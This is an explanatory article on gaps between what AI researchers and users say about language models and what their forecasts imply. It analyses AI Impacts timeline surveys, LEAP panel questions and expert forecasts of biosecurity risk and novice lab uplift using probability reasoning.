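# What AI researchers, evaluators and users say about language models, and what their predictions assume

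## Stated views and working assumptions

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. The people who build, test and use these models make claims about them, such as that a model reasons or only imitates, or that it can or cannot do a particular job. They also forecast what models will do, design tests for them and rely on their answers. Doing so makes sense only if certain assumptions about models are true, and those assumptions do not always match what the same people say.

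Suppose an engineer sincerely says that language models only recombine what they have read and cannot solve a new kind of problem. A colleague tells her that some mathematicians are writing a new set of problems, and asks how likely next year's best model is to solve one picked at random. She answers 80 percent. Her estimate seems to conflict with her stated view, since a program that cannot solve new problems should do badly on a new set.

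The engineer's opinion is a *stated view*: what a person says, when asked, about what a model is or how it will behave. A *working assumption* is what must be true of models for a person's prediction, test design or reliance to make sense, whether or not the person would say it. If the problems really are new, her 80 percent makes sense only if models can solve new problems, and she denies that they can. Behind both there is presumably a *mental model*, a person's internal picture of how a system works, which the person uses to predict what the system will do. (The word "model" does double duty here. The mental model is in the engineer's head and the language model is on a server.)

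### Professed theories and theories in use

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön drew a version of the distinction between stated views and working assumptions in their 1974 book *Theory in Practice*. Charles E. Brown, who was training administrators to reform schools, had asked them for advice. They came to suspect that the trainees struggled with new ideas less because the ideas were hard than because the trainees already had theories that determined what they did. When people are asked how they would behave in a situation, they usually give their *espoused theory*, the theory they say they follow. Their *theory-in-use* is the one that governs what they do. The two may conflict, and the person may or may not know it. Gall (2001) collects the main passages in *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice*.

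*Resource papers in action research* describes a contrast between two theories, one that fits what people say and one that fits what they do. This differs from the familiar complaint that people do not practise what they preach. Argyris and Schön gave both theories the same form: in situation S, if you want consequence C, do A, given assumptions a₁ to aₙ. Suppose someone has a forty-page contract to sign (S), wants to know what it commits them to (C), and asks a chatbot for a summary instead of reading it (A). The plan is sensible only if the chatbot leaves out no important clauses (a₁) and invents none (a₂). The person may never have thought about either assumption, and might even say that chatbots make things up all the time.

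Argyris and Schön compared inferring a theory-in-use from behavior to inferring grammar from speech. An observer proposes rules, checks them against what people do, and revises them. Argyris and Schön also claimed that the theory-in-use actually governs what the person does. "Working assumption" is a weaker term, meaning something that would have to be true for the behavior to be reasonable, whether or not the person believes it.

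People can also act on a theory in ways that keep them from finding out it is wrong. Argyris and Schön give the example of a teacher who thinks the students are stupid, treats them accordingly, gets stupid answers and counts those as proof. Similarly, a user who thinks a language model is useless for hard work, and therefore gives it only trivial jobs, might never see evidence against that belief.

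### What people can report about their own judgments

The engineer may not be able to say accurately how she arrived at 80 percent, because people can be unaware of what influenced their judgments. The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passersby in a shop looked at a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

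Another of their examples is closer to forecasting. Sixty students guessed how the average student would behave in three experiments. Some of them first learned what one supposedly random participant had done, which can act as an *anchor* that pulls later estimates towards it. The effect was huge in some cases and absent, or even slightly reversed, in others. The students reported the same moderate reliance on the anchor throughout, so their reports did not indicate when it had swayed them.

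Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked to explain a judgment often consult a general theory about what would plausibly cause such a judgment, rather than looking inward. Their answers are right when the theory happens to be right. The two psychologists admitted that they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, but added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

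Newer evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between movies that differed on nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had counted. The researchers compared these reports with the weights they inferred from each person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. For the homes, 147 decision scientists had guessed 0.44. Outside observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy recovered the weights less well than the person did, which suggests that people were drawing on more than their visible behavior. People were less accurate about the rule they had used to combine the attributes. Between 35 and 47 percent identified it fully, compared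 with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues gave people a labeled list of attributes and told them at the start to notice how they were choosing, whereas people in the stockings study had no reason to think of position as a factor. The engineer can probably say fairly well how much she relied on last year's test scores, but she is much less reliable on whether a number in her colleague's question influenced her.

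*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that sceptics have mistaken the causes of a decision process for the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On this view, the shoppers did not fail at introspection when they missed the effect of position. That may well be right, but it does not help much in the engineer's case, because her explanation will still omit any cause she cannot report.

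### Mental models of machines

In research on how people use computers, Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* distinguishes four things: the system (*t*); an accurate account of it, such as a designer or teacher produces (C(*t*)); the user's mental model of it (M(*t*)); and the researcher's account of that mental model (C(M(*t*))). The researcher's account can be wrong even when the user's model is right.

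Norman watched experienced people do arithmetic on pocket calculators while they thought aloud. They knew their understanding was patchy. They pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. Users of one type of calculator pressed ENTER more than necessary and often said they knew it was excessive. "It doesn't hurt to hit it extra," one said. Norman thought these habits were reasonable, because a person who owns several slightly different calculators can either remember the rules for each or follow one wasteful rule that works on all of them, and a few extra key presses take little effort. He concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people confuse similar devices with one another, and that they will gladly do extra physical work to save mental effort.

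According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a National Academies report, a person's picture of a system counts as a model if they can "run" it by imagining an action and working out the result. The report adds that one person may hold several models of the same system, and that the knowledge people use for routine work may differ from what they use when something goes wrong.

These pictures are hard to elicit. Volkamer and Renaud (2013), in *Mental Models*, review research in which people explained how bank machines work. Their explanations mixed old ideas with new ones and seemed to change as they spoke, so the interview may have created part of the model it was meant to record. In another study they cite, people's diagrams of a system predicted how well they could troubleshoot it, but what they said while thinking aloud was a weak predictor.

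People understand language models in different ways. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes findings by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro that when the chatbot produces nonsense, users with a computing background or long experience of such models treat it as an error and carry on, while novices think the machine is acting on its own account and find it uncanny. What people say about these systems can also change easily. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly than the others that the models have capacities such as intentions and memory. If a short video can change people's stated views, those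 views may not be a very stable standard to compare a forecast with.

### Why a forecast does not reveal a belief by itself

Return to the engineer's 80 percent. Suppose a share *f* of the mathematicians' problems will turn out to be variations on published ones, that the model solves a share *s* of those, and that it solves a share *n* of the problems that are really new. Then its chance on a problem picked at random is

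*f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *n*.

Suppose the engineer expects 90 percent of the problems to be variations, and expects the model to solve 90 percent of those and none of the rest. That gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or about 80 percent, so her forecast is consistent with her low opinion of models. But if she expects only 20 percent of the problems to be variations, those contribute 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and her forecast contradicts her opinion because the model must solve about 78 percent of the new problems to reach 80 percent overall.

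The colleague heard the same number in both cases, and one number cannot determine three unknowns. The engineer's answer also depends on how good she expects next year's model to be and what she thinks counts as solving a problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine made the same point about scientific experiments. A hypothesis yields a prediction only when combined with background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Similarly, when the engineer's forecast seems to clash with her stated view, she can remove the clash by changing her mind about models, the problems, or what her colleague was asking.

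### Coherence, calibration and conditional forecasts

Three ideas from probability forecasting help to make such clashes precise.

A person's probabilities are *coherent* if together they follow the rules of probability. Someone who gives a 60 percent chance that a model will pass a certain test by the end of 2030, but a 50 percent chance that one will pass it by the end of 2035, is incoherent, because any model that passes by 2030 has also passed by 2035. At those odds, the person would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a model passes by 2030, and would sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if one passes by 2035. The person would then lose at least 10 cents whatever happens.

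*Calibration* is agreement between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. If a forecaster says "80 percent" on fifty occasions and the event happens on forty of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. If it happens on thirty, the forecaster was overconfident. Calibration can only be judged over a run of forecasts, so nobody can say whether the engineer's single 80 percent is well calibrated. A person's probabilities can also be coherent with one another and still be poorly calibrated.

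A *conditional forecast* is a probability given on the assumption that some other event has happened. Suppose a manager gives a 70 percent chance that the firm will cut its support staff if a certain model comes out this year, and a 20 percent chance if it does not. If the manager thinks the release has a 30 percent chance, the overall chance of cuts should be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. If the manager instead puts the overall chance at 60 percent, the chance of release would have to be (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.8. Provided that the manager really holds the other figures, the working assumption is an 80 percent chance of release rather than the stated 30 percent.

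### Four explanations for an apparent gap

The engineer may have incoherent beliefs. She thinks that models cannot solve new kinds of problem, that most of the mathematicians' problems will be of new kinds, and that the model will probably solve a given one anyway. People can hold inconsistent beliefs for years if they never compare them. She might assume one thing about the model when she argues about AI at lunch and another when she has to estimate a probability. Once a colleague shows her the arithmetic, she has to drop at least one of these beliefs, and it is worth noting which.

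Or she may have a coherent forecast that rests on an outdated premise. Perhaps every problem set she ever worked with consisted largely of variations on old problems, and she expects the same again. If so, she needs new information about the problems, not a lesson in probability. This is easy to check by telling her that the mathematicians are removing variations and that only two in ten problems will still be variations. Her forecast should then fall from about 80 percent to 18 percent, with no change in her opinion of models. If it stays at 80 percent, it did not depend on that premise.

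She may also have understood the question differently from how her colleague meant it. He may have meant a full proof at the first attempt, while she pictured a correct final answer after as many tries as the model likes. Her stated view could just as easily have been misunderstood. By "a problem of a new kind" she may have meant one that founds a new branch of mathematics, which is compatible with expecting models to do very well on a fresh set of exercises. Asking her to rephrase both the question and her opinion will catch many of these misunderstandings, and it makes sense to do this early, since a misunderstanding can look exactly like incoherence.

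Finally, the 80 percent may be an automatic response that she would disown on reflection. She might say it whenever something seems likely, or she might be echoing a figure she had just read. Norman's calculator users are a mild case, since they pressed keys that they knew to be unnecessary, although some of them defended the habit when he asked. This possibility is the hardest of the four to establish by interview. The students who misjudged the anchor's influence were asked about it directly, immediately after making their estimates. A better method is to put the same question to comparable people, show them a different irrelevant number, and see whether the answers change. This tests whether such numbers sway people like the engineer in general, but not whether one swayed her on this occasion. If she withdraws her 80 percent when someone points out the clash, that is not enough to tell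 whether it was a reflex or one of two beliefs she really held.

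## AI researchers' dates for machines that can do all human work

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when machines will be able to do all human work. It asked the question in two ways that look nearly equivalent, but in 2023 the answers were 69 years apart.

### Every task and every job

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the two later surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded, 15 percent of those they reached. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, this was meant to keep people's opinions about AI risk from affecting whether they took part.

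To keep the survey short, the researchers asked each person a random selection of the questions. They analyzed 1,714 people's answers about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another 774 people's answers about *full automation of labor*, which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish" each one better than people do and at lower cost. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

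Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50 percent.

| Survey | Every task (50% chance) | Every occupation (50% chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

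Researchers' dates put high-level machine intelligence before full automation, and that order looks wrong. Being a surgeon is either one very complicated task or a bundle of smaller ones, such as reading scans, cutting, and deciding when to stop. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do a surgeon's job and every other job too. The definition of full automation even treats an occupation as a task, since it requires that people could build machines "to carry out the task" of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. But there are also tasks that nobody does for a living, so machines might be able to do every job before they can do every task. High-level machine intelligence should therefore arrive at the same time as full automation or later.

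The chance a person gives to machines being able to do every occupation by 2047 must likewise be at least as high as the chance they give to machines being able to do every task by then. But the people who answered about tasks gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, while those who answered about occupations gave only 10 percent by 2037 and did not reach 50 percent until 2116.

But different people gave the two dates, so nobody contradicted themselves. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have had similar opinions on average, and a gap this large is very unlikely to come from one group happening to contain more optimists. If every respondent would have put full automation no later than high-level machine intelligence, the two averages would have come out in that order as well. So some respondents would presumably have given the dates in the wrong order if asked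 the two questions separately. There is no way to tell which ones, or how many would have changed an answer if they had seen both questions together.

### Asking for the year or asking for the probability

A second inconsistency affects all the questions about dates. Half the respondents saw three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and gave the number of years until a milestone reached each one. The other half saw three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability that the milestone would be feasible by the end of each. Each respondent answered the same form of question throughout.

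In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34 years. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. A coherent forecaster would give the same dates in either form. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

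In a third method, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the combined forecast of 24 years for every task and far below the 93 years for every occupation.

Other changes of wording had little effect. AI Impacts asked about human extinction in three versions, one limited to the next hundred years and another specifically about losing control of AI, and the medians were all 5 or 10 percent. How a question is asked can have a much larger effect on people outside the field. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they had first seen the odds of some other unlikely events.

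### What might explain the 69 years

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the predicted dates for tasks and occupations differ. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), also titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, lists more possible explanations, and the survey's other results allow a rough test of several.

Respondents may take a "task" to be something small and well specified. A job also includes vague responsibilities, like noticing that a project is going wrong, which few people would call tasks. The dates for individual items give this reading some support. In 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper in 19 years, and to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27. Yet their forecast for AI to do *every* task was 24 years,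 so they were probably not picturing the hardest tasks on the list when they gave that date. However, a problem no human has solved is arguably not a task at which machines have to beat human workers. Respondents also thought the whole occupation of AI researcher would take longer to automate than any of the 39 listed tasks.

The evidence does not fit very well with the related idea that slow progress in robotics would delay only the date for occupations, because "task" suggests thinking and "occupation" suggests physical work. The list of tasks included folding laundry and wiring a new house, although each person saw only four items from it. People asked about occupations had to name one that would be among the last to be automated, and their most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77), health care (56) and management (49). If dexterity were the main obstacle,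 more people should have named plumbers and electricians.

Perhaps people answered one question about what machines could do and the other about what employers will let them do. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an event in the economy, and Grace and colleagues suspected from their test interviews that some people read it that way. If so, those people ignored an explicit instruction in one question and followed the same instruction in the other. Some surely did, but it is doubtful that enough did to move the average by 69 years.

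The conditions also differed. Only the people who answered about tasks had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Without that assumption, anyone who expects a catastrophe could coherently give a later date. Suppose this explains the gap between the forecasts, and that the group puts full automation by 2047 at 20 percent, a made-up figure between the 10 percent it gave for 2037 and the 50 percent it gave for 2116. If science goes on undisturbed, the chance should be at least 50 percent, to match the forecast for tasks. Let *q* be the chance that science does go on undisturbed. Then 0.5 × *q* can be at most 0.2, so *q* is at most 0.4. The researchers would have to see at least a 60 percent chance that something will badly disrupt science within 24 years. That is hard to believe, and the explanation also assumes that they read the preamble very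 closely.

The questions leading up to the occupations question seem a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be especially hard to automate. Full automation requires every occupation to be automated, so someone who has just decided that mathematicians won't be replaced until 2090 can hardly answer 2050. The question about tasks had no such lead-in. Its answer also depends on the last task to be automated, but it is easy to answer by thinking of a typical one. A future survey could test this explanation by first asking half the respondents which task machines will master last, and then asking everyone for a date for all tasks.

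Finally, the researchers may have no settled view of the future. Only 7.6 percent said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive. The predicted date for full automation moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues also had to discard 555 answers, from 206 people, in which a milestone became *less* likely to have happened as time went on. These are the only individual answers in the survey that are shown to be impossible, and some of the people who gave them had just misread the question. Sixty-seven of the 206 also gave probabilities that added up to 100 on a different question, apparently treating the three periods as alternatives.

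Vague beliefs would explain why the wording has so much influence, but not why the occupations date was more than sixty years later in all three surveys, since random variation would sometimes have made it earlier. The most likely explanation is that most respondents had no firm date in mind, and that the word "task" made them think of easier things than the list of jobs did. If so, the 2047 date rests on an assumption like "machines will be able to do any clearly defined piece of work", which is much weaker than the surveys' definition.

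The exact year 2116 is not very reliable. Respondents who gave probabilities considered nothing beyond 50 years, so part of that date comes from extending their curves past the last point they gave. The two forecasts still conflict, because they already differ for 2047, which is well within the range that everybody considered.

People who cite these surveys can easily lose track of the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes the gap of 69 years but describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical human, which is not the definition AI Impacts used. Under that definition the gap would not be puzzling, since most professions should be automated before all of them are.

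### Does seeing AI as a tool delay the date?

One commenter on the surveys suggests instead that people who think of AI as a tool may find the idea of automating every occupation absurd, because it would include managers, generals and heads of government and so amount to handing over control. They may therefore give a much later date for it than for automating "every task", which doesn't prompt the same reaction.

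*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. The 111 who answered, about two thirds of them academics, rated their agreement with nine statements. Thirty-seven percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who agreed with one of these statements tended to agree with the other, and to think that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view of AI. Fifty-one percent agreed that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, which is part of a second group of linked beliefs, the "uncontrollable agent" view.

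Many experts could hold some beliefs from both clusters, so the clusters don't quite amount to two camps of people. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is low enough to allow this overlap, and the average ratings for the tool statements were near the middle of the scale. The sample was also small and included only about ten AI safety researchers.

The survey is of limited use as evidence about dates. Field asked when people *should* build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Those with the tool view wanted it sooner, but someone may want AGI soon and still expect it late. The closest thing to a forecast was that 42 percent agreed AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", but that statement mixes a date with an attitude to risk.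 Field also didn't ask about tasks and occupations separately. The proposal remains possible, and it has slight support from the AI Impacts survey, in which 49 people named a management job as one of the last to be automated. But nearly twice as many named a job in computing or mathematics, and few people would mind handing over control of those jobs.

### A panel that predicts its own verdict

To follow expert opinion more closely, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. Every month, LEAP surveys AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and *superforecasters* (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments).

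One question in the first round described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots make coffee in some modern homes. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in weeks. When the results came out in November 2025, a reader complained on an online forum that the slowest option already assumed a lot of progress and left no option for people who expected less. One of the report's authors replied that panelists were to pick the scenario that matched best, so the slow one also covered anything slower, and added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

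The same critic then raised a more serious problem. Panelists had estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. They had not estimated the probability of any scenario, but the institute had announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress.

A share of votes differs from a probability. Let *r* be the chance that progress really is rapid, and suppose that a share *a* of the panel would choose "rapid" if it is and a share *b* would choose it anyway if it is not. The expected share of the vote is then

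*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

If the panel always reaches the right verdict unanimously (*a* = 1, *b* = 0), an expected share of 23 percent means a 23 percent chance. If panelists would be divided whatever happens, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, the same share means a chance of only 10 percent. Some panelists may have reported the most likely vote instead of the expected share. A person who thinks there is a 51 percent chance of an unmistakable explosion in AI abilities and a 49 percent chance of no progress might then reasonably answer 100 percent.

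The report's author at first defended calling the figures probabilities, on the grounds that asking people to predict a group's later judgment is an established technique. By early December 2025 the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert believes 23 percent of panelists will say rapid progress is the closest match. That description is accurate, but the experts' own probability of rapid progress is still unknown because nobody asked for it. The complaint about the slow scenario was weaker from the start, and later evidence has weakened it further. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores forecasts from the past 18 months and finds that AI experts expected too little progress and superforecasters expected even less.

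### Where expert dates stand now

AI Impacts ran its survey a fourth time in 2024. At the end of October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published them. The much-quoted 2047 date is therefore more than three years old. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Like Field's question about when to build AGI, this concerns what should happen.

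The best recent source for dates is the eighth round of LEAP, from April and May 2026, summarized in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This time the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 percent. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, but their date was 2047.

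The 2050 is a conditional forecast and easy to misquote. An 80 percent chance of AGI this century, with half of that falling by 2050, makes 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. An even chance overall therefore comes somewhere between those years. (This treats the two medians as if one person had given both, so it is only approximate.)

The institute's definition of AGI is also in most respects easier to meet than either of AI Impacts' milestones. It covers only mainly non-physical occupations, and in each of them the system has to outperform a worker at the 90th percentile on 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as the human. An easier milestone should come sooner, but the date given for this one is later than 2047, the year AI researchers gave for machines that can do every task. The panels were different, and so were the questions,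 since a majority has to agree that AGI exists. Still, the institute's definition includes the word "every" before "occupation", which may have led people to give later dates here as well.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also track changes in individuals' views, which AI Impacts' design cannot. Among experts who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought the most likely outcome for 2040 was that AI would rank as a "technology of the century", like electricity, grew from 38 to 53 percent.

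Some full-time forecasters have moved their predictions much further. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. In 2023 the researchers who answered AI Impacts' question about every task gave a 10 percent chance by 2027. The 2026 forecasters have a detailed model of AI progress, but they are only a handful of people and no substitute for a survey of the field.

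## Biosecurity experts' risk estimates and what they assumed models could do

Anyone who estimates how dangerous AI will be in 2028 has to assume what it will be able to do by then. The organization that runs LEAP has twice asked experts about both the danger and the abilities, so those experts' assumptions are easier to check than most.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the first study, from 2025. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent.

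Participants then estimated the same risk again, this time assuming that language models had reached various levels of ability. One of the thirteen scenarios used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If a model tested in the first quarter of 2026 matched the best of five teams of virologists, the median expert thought the risk would be 1.5 percent, five times the earlier estimate. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

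Most participants did not expect a model to match the top team of virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, then compared models with the virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, months after the survey.

### What 0.3 and 1.5 percent imply

The two risk estimates contain an assumption about how soon models would do well on the test. Let *q* be the chance that a model would match the top team in early 2026, and let *b* be the risk, in percent, if none would. The rule that applied to the manager's forecast of staff cuts, the law of total probability, gives

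0.3 = 1.5 × *q* + *b* × (1 − *q*), so *q* = (0.3 − *b*) ÷ (1.5 − *b*).

The highest possible value of *q* is 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 20 percent, when *b* is zero. But *b* is presumably well above zero, because people can cause an epidemic without help from a language model. If *b* is 0.2, *q* is 0.1 ÷ 1.3, or about 8 percent.

This would be a sound inference about one person who gave both figures. The survey's figures are medians, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose there were only three experts:

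| | Chance of the ability | Risk with it | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Expert B | 50% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Expert C | 10% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Each row satisfies the law of total probability. The median overall risk is 0.3 percent and the median risk with the ability is 1.5 percent, as in the survey, yet two of the three experts put the probability of the ability at 50 percent. In any group with these medians, at least one person must put it at 20 percent or less, but most of them need not. The 8 percent is therefore only an illustration of what the experts may have assumed.

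If the median participant expected a model to match the top team only after 2030, a chance of about 8 percent that one would do so by early 2026 is reasonable. The experts' answers therefore look consistent as a group. They thought the risk in 2028 was low partly because they thought, wrongly, that the ability was still years away.

### After a model matched the top team

A conditional forecast commits the forecaster to a specific estimate if the condition is met. An expert who puts the risk at 1.5 percent if a model matches the top team should raise their estimate to 1.5 percent on learning that one has, unless something else has changed.

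A later panel suggests that experts' estimates did not rise like this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a second survey by the institute, of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The institute ran it after August 2025, at least four months after o3's result. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, a definition slightly easier to meet than the earlier one. The median estimate was again 0.3 percent.

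The second panel may have been more sceptical than the first from the start, and some of its members may not have heard about o3. The 1.5 percent may also never have been a good guide to what experts would think once a model had done well on the test. People who had to imagine such a model in advance may have pictured AI suddenly becoming far more powerful in general, whereas the actual result was one more high score for a commercial chatbot. Several of the other scenarios raised the median estimate by about as much, as one would expect if people were reacting to the idea of a big advance rather than to the details.

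### A trial with 153 novices

The second survey also asked for a forecast of a trial whose result would soon be known. Active Site, a research nonprofit, was testing whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 to work out a series of biology tasks for themselves. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters turned off. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

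The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people without models did so, and four of the 77 with them. The panel had expected much more:

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in the comparisons they tested. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts to see how much the order of the groups depended on chance, the order stayed the same in more than 75 percent of the samples.

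The trial's designers had been even more optimistic than the panel as a whole. To decide how many participants they needed, they assumed that 18.8 percent would succeed without models and 40.4 percent with them.

Such overestimates may have arisen partly because success meant completing all three tasks. A forecaster who gave a novice with a model a 65 percent chance at each task, and treated the tasks as independent, would put the chance of completing all three at about 27 percent (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65), which was the panel's median. Among the people with models, 69 percent completed one of the tasks, but only 16 and 18 percent completed the other two. Hong and colleagues had thought the task that most people completed would be hard to learn without a teacher.

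The panel's median forecast for the group with models was 27 percent, or about 21 of the 77 people, which was far too high, since only four succeeded. It is less clear how wrong the panel was about the difference that models make. Its median forecasts of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them imply that people are 2.25 times as likely to succeed with models. The ratio in the trial was 0.79, but with only nine successes across both groups, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2.25. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

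To get a better estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in the trial (three core tasks and two others) after seeing the results. This gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the furthest off, but their medians imply a ratio of 1.33, much closer to the pooled estimate than the superforecasters' ratio of about 2. In percentage points, the superforecasters expected a slightly smaller effect than the virologists, 8 points against 10. Seventeen virologists are too few to settle the matter, and a ratio of two medians is not any one person's forecast. But the virologists' main mistake may have been about beginners rather than about models, since people with years of experience can easily forget how hard the work was at first.

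The models did seem to help with parts of the work. The people who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of them completed the easiest core task, compared with 55 percent of those without models. The difference on that task could be due to chance (*P* = 0.059), although it was statistically significant among the people who attended nearly all the sessions.

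### From a test score to practical help

The two surveys found errors in opposite directions. The first panel expected models to need more than five years to match top virologists on a test, and o3 did it within months. The second expected the models of 2025 to be much more useful to novices than they turned out to be. Being generally too impressed or too unimpressed by AI would explain only one of these errors. (Forecasters have underestimated models on other benchmarks too.)

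A more likely explanation is that people assumed test scores and practical usefulness would go together. That assumption would lead people who thought language models were not much use in a laboratory to predict low scores on a test about laboratory problems, and people who had seen very high scores to predict that the models would be useful in the laboratory. One of the trial's co-authors, in an account published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialties. A forecaster who knew that could easily expect novices advised by o3 to do well. The two panels were made up of different people, however, so no individual is known to have made both mistakes.

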